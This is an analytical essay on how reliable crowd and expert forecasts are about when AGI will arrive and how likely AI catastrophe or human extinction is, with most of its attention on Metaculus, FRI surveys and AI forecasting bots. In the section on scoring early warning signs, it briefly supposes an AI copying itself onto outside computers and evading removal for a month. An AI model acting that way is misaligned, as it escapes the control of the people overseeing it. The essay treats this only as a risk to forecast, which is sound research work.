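Users also choose which questions to answer. Someone who considers AGI science fiction has little reason to forecast when it will arrive. Suppose a site has 10,000 users, half of whom expect AGI before 2040. If 30% of those people forecast on the question but only 10% of the others do, the question gets 2,000 forecasters, and three-quarters of them expect AGI before 2040, compared with half of all users.

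Most people who sign up for something on Metaculus do rather little. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives figures for three rounds of the Metaculus Cup, the site's seasonal tournament:

| Cup | Entrants | Forecast on more than 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 |

The number of entrants doubled in spring 2026, but the number of really active ones barely changed. Unlike the Cup, the AGI questions offer no prizes or quick results, so the share of their forecasters who are active is probably no larger.

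The newest 59 forecasts on the general AI question carry half the weight, so newcomers can make up a large part of the active crowd when few existing users update. At the rate people joined that question between February and August 2025, 59 newcomers arrive in about six weeks.

### The founder and the funders

Aguirre now runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of AGI. In March 2025 he published *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on why and how to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. An early forecast for AGI makes his campaign look more urgent. The largest known grant to Metaculus came from Open Philanthropy, which also spends heavily on AI safety. Readers may reasonably ask whether concern about AI has biased the forecast.

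They have certainly influenced which questions people forecast on. A user, presumably Aguirre, wrote the criteria for weak AGI, and in 2023 Metaculus and his institute held a workshop that produced forecasts on AI risk and policy. Partners who pay for a tournament naturally want questions on their own subject. Even when every forecast is honest, the choice of questions affects what readers take from the site. In October 2026, Metaculus gave September 2027 for the weak criteria and November 2030 for the general ones, so the easier question gave people a date about three years earlier to quote. A site with many questions about AI catastrophe can also give readers the impression that catastrophe is the main thing to expect from AI.

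Changing the median on a fixed question is much harder. A new forecast among 1,900 has about 1.2% of the total weight. If Aguirre put all his probability before November 2030, the crowd's probability for that period would rise from 50% to 50.6%, and the median would move about three weeks earlier. Another sixty forecasts would halve that effect.

A group could move the median more than one person could. Ten people who forecast one after another would have about 11% of the weight, and if they all chose very early dates, they could make the median roughly eight months earlier until others updated. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this. The general AI date also moved more than three years later between February and October 2025, while Aguirre was campaigning, and a campaigner would have wanted it to move earlier.

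The more plausible route is recruitment. A site founded and funded by people who worry about AI, and advertised where such people gather, will attract others who share their expectations. Suppose the worried users give AGI by 2035 a 70% chance and everyone else gives it 40%. The average is 60% if the worried users make up two-thirds of the crowd and 50% if they make up one-third, even if everyone reports their beliefs honestly.

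However, some people worry about AI because they studied it and concluded that AGI was close, and a crowd without them would know less. The suspicion of bias would be much stronger if Metaculus users had overestimated AI progress in every period, but they have overestimated it in some cases and underestimated it in others.

### Copying and circular evidence

Once Metaculus reveals the community forecast, copying it is a sensible way to earn points. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the community forecast averages a Peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the site's top ten in every two-year period since 2016.

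If each user enters a date halfway between their own view and the community's, the community average still settles in the long run at the average of the users' own views, so this habit adds no bias by itself. But users whose real views are twenty years apart would enter dates only ten years apart, making the crowd look more united than it is. The crowd would also respond more slowly to news. If news moves everyone's own date ten years earlier, the first round of updates moves the community date by five years, the second by another two and a half, and so on.

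No one knows how many people copy others' forecasts on the AGI questions. If many did, the crowd should update too slowly, but the test on 199 AI questions suggested the opposite.

Circularity outside the site is harder to rule out. Articles about AI timelines cite Metaculus, and Metaculus users read such articles before they forecast. Some of the same people are also involved in both Metaculus and writing about timelines. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, offered prizes in 2022 for written explanations of forecasts on selected Metaculus questions. His group later helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and in June 2025 Metaculus launched a set of forecasting questions about it.

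The main danger for readers is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a reader gives even odds that AGI will arrive before 2035, and that an early date from either Metaculus or an expert would alone raise those odds to 3 to 1. If the two forecasts are independent, together they justify odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. If the expert took the date from Metaculus, they justify only 3 to 1, or 75%.

Individual forecasters tend to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who have published several AGI forecasts. Only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier over 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The Metaculus date for general AI followed a broadly similar path. All of them may simply have reacted to the same AI releases, which would be reasonable. But *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*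 also treats other people's updates as evidence for updating one's own forecast. If many forecasters do this, one piece of news can move a date several times.

### What other groups expect

A group with different members and different habits offers a partial check on shared bias. The table compares Metaculus with three others.

| Group | When asked | Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
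|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Oct 2026 | About 1,900 volunteers, with most weight on recent forecasts | One system passes a long Turing test, exams and coding problems, and assembles a model car | Nov 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | Invited AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
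| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | People with excellent records, mostly on geopolitics | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Dec 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Dec 2024 | The same survey | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | Two of its forecasters | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | mid-2028 and mid-2030 |

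The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies forecasting methods and regularly surveys a panel about AI. Most of its superforecasters earned that title in the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, but 300 days is short compared with the decades in the AGI question. A Metaculus user can enter a date in seconds, whereas *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts on FRI's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

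Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a high bar for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. A footnote instead describes the question as asking for the first year in which AI outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of such tasks, which leaves some doubt about the definition.

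People often quote the experts' median date of 2050 without its condition, which is that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it happens, a quarter of the probability falls before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. Multiplying one median answer by another is only approximate, but the experts' unconditional median is probably around 2057.

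AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, the researchers' date for machines that do everything better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest. AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. They are therefore best compared with the Metaculus forecast for general AI from that time, which was 2031, 11 years earlier than the researchers' date.

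Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the survey replied. Its authors think it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less at these conferences than they used to. These people might well have given earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues mention that surveys may also be biased in the other direction, because they may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their own field.

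The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, relies on a mathematical model and its staff's judgement, not on a large sample. Its milestone, the Automated Coder, is much narrower than AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI that a leading AI company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers to do so. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), a short news item, gives the two dates in the table. By August the group had moved its dates slightly earlier. An AI could reach this milestone and still be unable to assemble a model car, so these dates don't conflict with a general AI date of November 2030.

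### How much the definitions explain

The FRI experts' unconditional date is about 24 years later than the Metaculus date, which was February 2033 as of June 2026. Different definitions could account for the whole difference, since a change of wording can shift one group's date by more than any two groups in the table differ. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the date for machines that can do every task was 56 years earlier than the date for machines that can take over every occupation, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports an even larger gap, from 2047 to 2116.

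Metaculus users' forecasts change less when the definition changes. In June 2026 their dates for weak and general AI were four years and eight months apart. If switching from the Metaculus criteria to FRI's had a similar effect, it would explain about a fifth of the gap.

It also isn't entirely clear whether FRI's definition should make its date earlier or later. The definition covers every kind of office work and limits cost, which should make the date later, but it requires no robot, which should make the date earlier. It depends, too, on a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, and people may keep arguing about that for years after the technology arrives.

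Under a single definition, the FRI panel's experts and superforecasters gave dates only three years apart, even though they know very different things. That suggests the definition matters more than who answers. But the panel also seems to have expected slow progress on a measure that leaves little room for interpretation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task an AI can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new model from Anthropic. Some of the gap in AGI dates therefore probably reflects real disagreement about the speed of AI progress. Asking both groups the same question at the same time would show how much, but nobody seems to have done so.

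Experts also disagree with one another at least as much as they disagree with the Metaculus crowd, which a single median date for experts doesn't show. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

### AI forecasters

Many of the forecasters in recent tournaments have been AI systems. Their independence matters too, because they may soon produce or influence most forecasts about AI.

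FutureEval, the benchmark that Metaculus launched in February 2026, tests AI in two ways. On its leaderboard, well-known AI models answer questions from a fixed prompt. Developers also enter their own forecasting bots in tournaments with $175,000 in prizes a year. In a June 2026 copy of the leaderboard, the best model scored 19.5, while the community appears to have scored 22.4 and the Pro Forecasters 36. Metaculus had projected that AI would pass the community by April. The leaderboard lags behind the newest models, though, because Metaculus can score them only after questions resolve.

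The specialised bots came much closer. Between January and April 2026, ten Pros and the ten best bots forecast on the same 99 questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The Pros won by an average of 1.25 points per question, a lead small enough to be luck. A year earlier they had won by 20 points. Their lead tends to be larger on numeric and multiple-choice questions than on yes-or-no questions, which may matter for AGI because the answer to the AGI question is a date.

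AIs took first and second place in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. While the tournament was still running, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Events with a 15% chance do happen, so this result alone doesn't make the forecast bad, but it fits the users' earlier tendency to underestimate AI on benchmarks.

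The victory is limited evidence about AGI forecasts. The Cup covers about four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compared such tournaments to exhibition matches. FRI claimed in July that AI had drawn level with superforecasters, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compared constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Astral Codex Ten considers it an open question how far AI's success extends beyond traditional forecasting questions.

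Metaculus appears to leave bots out of the community forecast by default, which stops a developer with a hundred bot accounts from outweighing the human users. But a person can still ask an AI model for a date and enter the answer, and Telling the Future reports that top human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis.

### One model in many minds

If many users consult AI, the crowd's independence depends on whether different models make different mistakes. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had already resolved. He calculated each forecast's error as the stated probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated forecasters, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, slightly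 fewer than Spiro's figure of 1.3.

This correlation is weaker evidence of shared bias than it seems, because an unexpected outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Suppose every event has a 20% or an 80% chance, and two forecasters each miss the true chance by 20 points, upwards or downwards at random and independently. The outcome's unpredictability contributes the same error to both forecasters, with a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Each forecaster's own mistake adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the variance. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.16/0.20, or 0.8, even though their mistakes are independent.

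Spiro found better evidence in the direction of the errors. All three models gave too much probability to Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. On technology questions from before ChatGPT, the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of Yes by 25 points, and so did the models on average. That comparison includes only 16 questions, but it agrees with Dillon's finding that the crowd expected too many AI developments. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may get a version of what many people already believed.

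Bot makers have noticed that different models tend to make similar errors. One open-source bot combines several leading models and includes Grok because Grok's errors differ more from those of the others. Metaculus found that adding bots to a team stopped helping at around ten bots and then made the team less accurate. In a survey of developers, nine of the ten highest-placed respondents said they used GPT-5.4.

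Spiro also tested whether AI had already influenced the crowd. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, he compared the community forecast from before November 2022 with the one from February 2023. The community forecasts had moved towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but they had also moved towards the correct answers. Once he allowed for that, the models' influence was too small to distinguish from zero.

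The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he measured, so some influence remains possible. At the upper end of his 95% range, a model forecast 20 points above the crowd's would have raised the crowd's forecast by about 1.5 points. More importantly, hardly anyone was using AI to forecast in February 2023, and the models in the study came out later. The result is therefore weak evidence about 2026, when anyone can get a detailed forecast from an AI in minutes.

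Suppose every user gives 30% weight to an AI's date for AGI and 70% to their own, and the AI's date is ten years too late. Even if the users' own errors cancel out completely, the community date will be three years too late, whether 200 or 20,000 people forecast.

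## Forecasting catastrophe and extinction

Many people who follow forecasts of when AGI will arrive fear that it could kill a large part of humanity, and Metaculus has separate questions about that. Aguirre wanted numerical forecasts of such risks from the start, and in a 2016 essay he complained about experts who wouldn't put a number on a catastrophe. Metaculus users now give figures for several kinds of catastrophe, but scoring gives them little reason to get the figures right, because no one would be alive to receive a score if humanity died out.

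### The Ragnarök questions

Most of Metaculus's figures on catastrophe come from the *Ragnarök Question Series* (Besiroglu, 2018), a set of linked questions by a user called Tamay Besiroglu. The series is named after the end of the world in Norse myth and covers nuclear war, disease, climate disasters, nanotechnology and AI.

The series begins with Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), which resolves Yes if the population falls by at least 10% in any period of five years or less. From a population of about eight billion, a 10% fall is a net loss of 800 million people. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, which compares such forecasts, quotes Metaculus's rule that AI counts as the cause if the catastrophe results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". For near-extinction, the population must also fall by at least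 95% within 25 years, as Besiroglu explains in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*. A fall of 95% could still leave 400 million people alive.

The table gives the community's medians on the three questions that concern AI.

| Question | October 2024 | 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 30% | 35% | 33% (October 2025) |
| AI as the cause, given a catastrophe | 37% | 28% | 25% (June 2026) |
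| Near-extinction, given an AI catastrophe | 68% | 22% | 22% (August 2025) |
| All three multiplied | 7.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

The last row multiplies the linked probabilities, the method Aguirre sketched for nuclear war. With the 2025 figures, the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.35 × 0.28, or 9.8%. Multiplying that by 0.22 gives a 2.2% probability of an AI catastrophe that kills nearly everyone.

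The forecasts behind these medians vary widely. On the question about AI as the cause in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 13% to 54%. By June 2026, 468 forecasters had answered that question.

The overall figure fell by more than two-thirds between October 2024 and August 2025, almost entirely because of one question. The chance of an AI catastrophe barely changed, from 11.1% to 9.8%, but the chance that such a catastrophe would nearly wipe out humanity fell from 68%, the median on Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, to 22%. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) put it at 45%, probably in early 2025, with the middle half of forecasts between 13% and 86%. Only 241 people had answered by then, and because the site gives recent forecasts more weight, the newest 20 made up about half of the total weight. A small group of new or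 returning users could have caused the whole drop, and it is hard to think of any news from those months that would have made an AI catastrophe so much less deadly.

### What the multiplication loses

Multiplying the chance of an AI catastrophe by the chance that such a catastrophe nearly ends humanity is only strictly correct when both numbers describe one person's beliefs. For example, a sceptic might put these chances at 2% and 10%, and a worried user at 50% and 80%. Their individual forecasts of near-extinction from AI are then 0.2% and 40%, which average 20.1%. Averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying gives 26% × 45%, or 11.7%.

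The error arises because the sceptic's 10% counts as much as the worried user's 80% on the conditional question, even though the sceptic thinks the condition is very unlikely to be met. Real forecasters seem to follow this pattern. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that people who gave high figures for one risk tended to give high figures for the others.

Medians can lose even more information. lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) had a median of 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. With 44 forecasters, it had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. Since half of those forecasts were at or below 1%, the other half must have averaged at least 37%. Someone who trusts every user equally should use the mean, because a 40% chance of disaster matters however many people say 1%. However, a few frivolous entries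 of 99% can distort a mean much more than a median.

Different people also answer each question. In October 2025, about 1,800 users put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1% in jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). The 76 people on lbiii's question put the chance of AI alone reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people at 2%. Both figures can be right only if humanity recovers from such a collapse at least half the time. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* considers this very unlikely, and cites a review of many species in which the median estimate of the smallest population that can survive in the wild was 4,169. Forty-four forecasters put the chance of extinction within 20 years at only 22% if the population fell below 400 million.

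The estimates also depended on how forecasts were aggregated. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, the Ragnarök community forecasts once implied a 12.16% chance of a 95% population decline from any cause, while the Metaculus Prediction implied 3.66%. The Metaculus Prediction has since been retired, so readers can no longer see when the two disagree.

### A score only survivors can collect

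A commenter quoted under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* recommends giving extinction the lowest possible probability. If humanity survives, the forecaster gets the most points possible, and if it doesn't, no one will be interested in the outcome. The commenter called this "pseudo humorous", but the mathematics is correct.

Consider someone who believes extinction has a 10% chance and reports a probability *q*. On an ordinary question with a log score, the expected score would be

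0.9 × ln(1 − *q*) + 0.1 × ln *q*.

An honest 10% gives −0.325, and the site's minimum of 0.1% gives −0.692, so honesty wins easily. But no one can collect the score for extinction, so only the part of the formula for survival remains:

0.9 × ln(1 − *q*).

A forecaster who believes the risk of extinction is 10%, but who is scored only if humanity survives, has an expected log score of about −0.095 for honestly reporting 10% and −0.001 for reporting 0.1%. The expected score keeps rising as the reported probability falls, so the forecaster does best by reporting the lowest probability the site allows. On Metaculus's Baseline scale, reporting 0.1% instead of 10% would earn about 15 more points if humanity survived.

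Smaller catastrophes cause less distortion because most forecasters would survive them. Let *p* be the forecaster's real belief, and let *s* be their chance of surviving if the event happens, divided by their chance if it doesn't. The report with the highest expected score is then

*q* = *sp* / (1 − *p* + *sp*).

For a 10% fall in population, *s* is about 0.9, so someone who believes the probability is 35% should report 33%. The problem is much worse for near-extinction. If one person in twenty survives the worst kind of AI catastrophe and nine in ten survive a milder one, *s* is about 0.06, and someone who believes the probability is 50% should report only about 5%.

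Forecasters don't seem to lower their forecasts strategically. If they did, the near-extinction question could hardly have stood at 68%. Some low forecasts on the extinction question could still be strategic. In January 2025, Metaculus showed a lower quartile of exactly 0.1% on that question, so at least a quarter of the weighted forecasts were apparently at the minimum. But someone who sincerely believes the chance is one in a million also has to enter 0.1%, so the distribution doesn't show whether these forecasts are strategic or sincerely optimistic.

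The distant reward makes strategic forecasting even less likely. One user in the same discussion estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus would exist in 2100, a 1% chance that a given forecaster would still be alive, and a 15% chance that such a forecaster would still care. Together these give odds of about one in 11,000, so the extra 15 points are worth roughly a thousandth of a point today. Another participant argued that even the slightest concern for accuracy should outweigh that incentive.

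The same discount also removes nearly all of the reward for accuracy. A user who spends a week studying nuclear winter can expect practically the same score as one who types a number in two seconds. Extinction questions with nearer deadlines, such as five years, do give users a real incentive to report a low number, because most can expect to collect their points if humanity survives.

Prediction markets have a similar problem, because a bet on extinction can never pay out. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid it with a market on Manifold about AI wiping out humanity before 2030. The market closes in 2027, before anyone can know the answer, and traders gain or lose according to how the price has moved by then. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports a price of 13%, against 5% on a similar market without this arrangement. The gap could reflect how much the usual incentive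 to bet against extinction lowers the price, or Yudkowsky's market may attract people who share his fears. Traders in his market also profit from predicting other traders' opinions, which may have little to do with the real risk.

### Ways to reward forecasters sooner

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts" on this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

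One proposed remedy, reciprocal scoring, judges forecasts against another group's answer instead of the unknown outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the organisers pay for accuracy as soon as both groups have answered. A forecaster who expects the others to be careful and well informed has good reason to estimate the real risk carefully, since that estimate is probably the best guide to what they will say.

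Reciprocal scoring avoids both the long wait for an outcome and the problem that forecasters can't be rewarded after extinction, but it can't correct an error that both groups share. It can also penalize people who know something the others don't. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 1% scores best by answering 1%.

Organisers can also ask about early signs of danger. For example, a forecaster who gives AI extinction a 5% chance might think there is a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself onto outside computers and evade removal for a month. The forecaster might put extinction at 15% if this happens and 2.5% if it doesn't, which is consistent with the original 5%, since 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%. In 2030 the organisers will know whether an AI escaped and can score the 20%. But they can't score the 15% or the 2.5%, which show how much the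 forecaster thinks an escape would change the risk. FRI has posted conditional questions of this kind about AI extinction on Metaculus, though few people have answered them.

The simplest alternative is to ask people what they think without scoring them. This removes any incentive to lie but also any reward for careful thought, and the answers can depend heavily on the wording. In a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. A commenter on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* wondered whether the high estimates for AI came partly from asking for percentages. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that experts and superforecasters were probably less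 susceptible. That seems plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change a forecast by a factor of 1,000.

Experts can be inconsistent too. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points out that AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a higher probability to extinction or permanent disempowerment from loss of control over AI than to the same outcomes from AI in any way. On the most natural reading, loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined.

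### The tournament of 2022

FRI tested several of these ideas in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged each expert group with a superforecaster group for another round of debate and new forecasts. They offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030, and bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

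The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, defined by the same 10% threshold that Metaculus uses, the figures were about 12% and 2%. The 2025 Metaculus forecasts fall between the two groups' on both measures, at 9.8% for a catastrophe and 2% for a population below 5,000. The tournament also used 5,000 as its threshold for extinction.

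*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of debate, neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Moving from 0.38% to 3% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by about eight. If one side really knew more, it doesn't seem impossible to find that much evidence in four months.

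The format may have been partly to blame. One participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details of a forecast had faded, and that teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another wanted calls so that people could examine each other's assumptions properly. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts may also have been an unusual sample, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters.

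Outsiders have read the results in different ways. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* assumes, while admitting that this may be bias, that people who give very low figures don't understand the problem of aligning AI with human aims. It says that a personal account by Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, fits this assumption. The blogger Scott Alexander joked that if neither group had updated on learning what the other believed, he didn't need to update either. The deadlock does give an outsider little reason to prefer one group's figure to the other's.

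The tournament also exposed weaknesses in the proposed remedies. The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities to every kind of catastrophe. They may have been better judges, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do, which makes prediction easier for anyone whose own opinion is close to the middle. Short-range indicators didn't explain the dispute either. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 of them, so the answers to most of those questions probably won't show which camp was right about extinction.

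### Which side was more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
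| Score reached on MMLU, a test of professional knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from rapid progress in language models, so the strength of the combined evidence is much closer to that of a single outcome.

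The experts didn't have this advantage on other subjects. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

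FRI also found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so people can't settle the dispute about extinction by trusting the forecasters who have been most accurate so far. A forecaster who assumes nothing will change would do well on many short-range questions and also predict that humanity will never die out, which no past year could have disproved.

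More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A Yes would be further evidence that the superforecasters underestimate AI, but both groups could agree that AGI exists and still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

### Numbers for a budget

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* finds none of the available forecasts reliable, partly because some of them differ more than tenfold. Its author usually believes Metaculus forecasts, except on extinction, and puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%. One defence of Metaculus, made in the comments on Besiroglu's post, is that its errors are unusually easy to see because its forecasts are public and exact. For example, anyone can check the contradictions between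 the site's extinction questions. Other sources may have larger errors that nobody can find.

That is a good reason for Metaculus to keep asking these questions, but not for anyone to rely on a particular answer. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* argues that even a 2% risk is unacceptable, since few people would board a plane with a one in fifty chance of crashing. It also argues that a fall in the forecasts after a treaty would suggest that the treaty had helped. The plane argument works equally well for a 0.4% risk. The treaty argument is weaker, because the near-extinction forecast fell by 46 points in less than a year without a treaty.

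Aguirre wanted to use such numbers to divide money between risks in proportion to their likelihood, so the ratios matter more than the absolute levels. Besiroglu's figures from the Metaculus Prediction in September 2023 were a 3.39% chance of near-extinction from AI, 0.06% from nuclear war and 0.07% from engineered pathogens. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and about 0.01% from engineered pathogens. The risk from AI is therefore 48 times the risk from engineered pathogens according to Metaculus and 38 times according to the superforecasters, which is surprisingly close. But it is 57 times the risk from nuclear war according to Metaculus, and only about five times according to either group in the tournament.

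A funder following Aguirre's rule would put AI first whichever source it used, but the ratio of its nuclear budget to its AI budget could differ elevenfold depending on the source. The funder would also need to know how much risk each extra dollar removes, which none of these questions covers.
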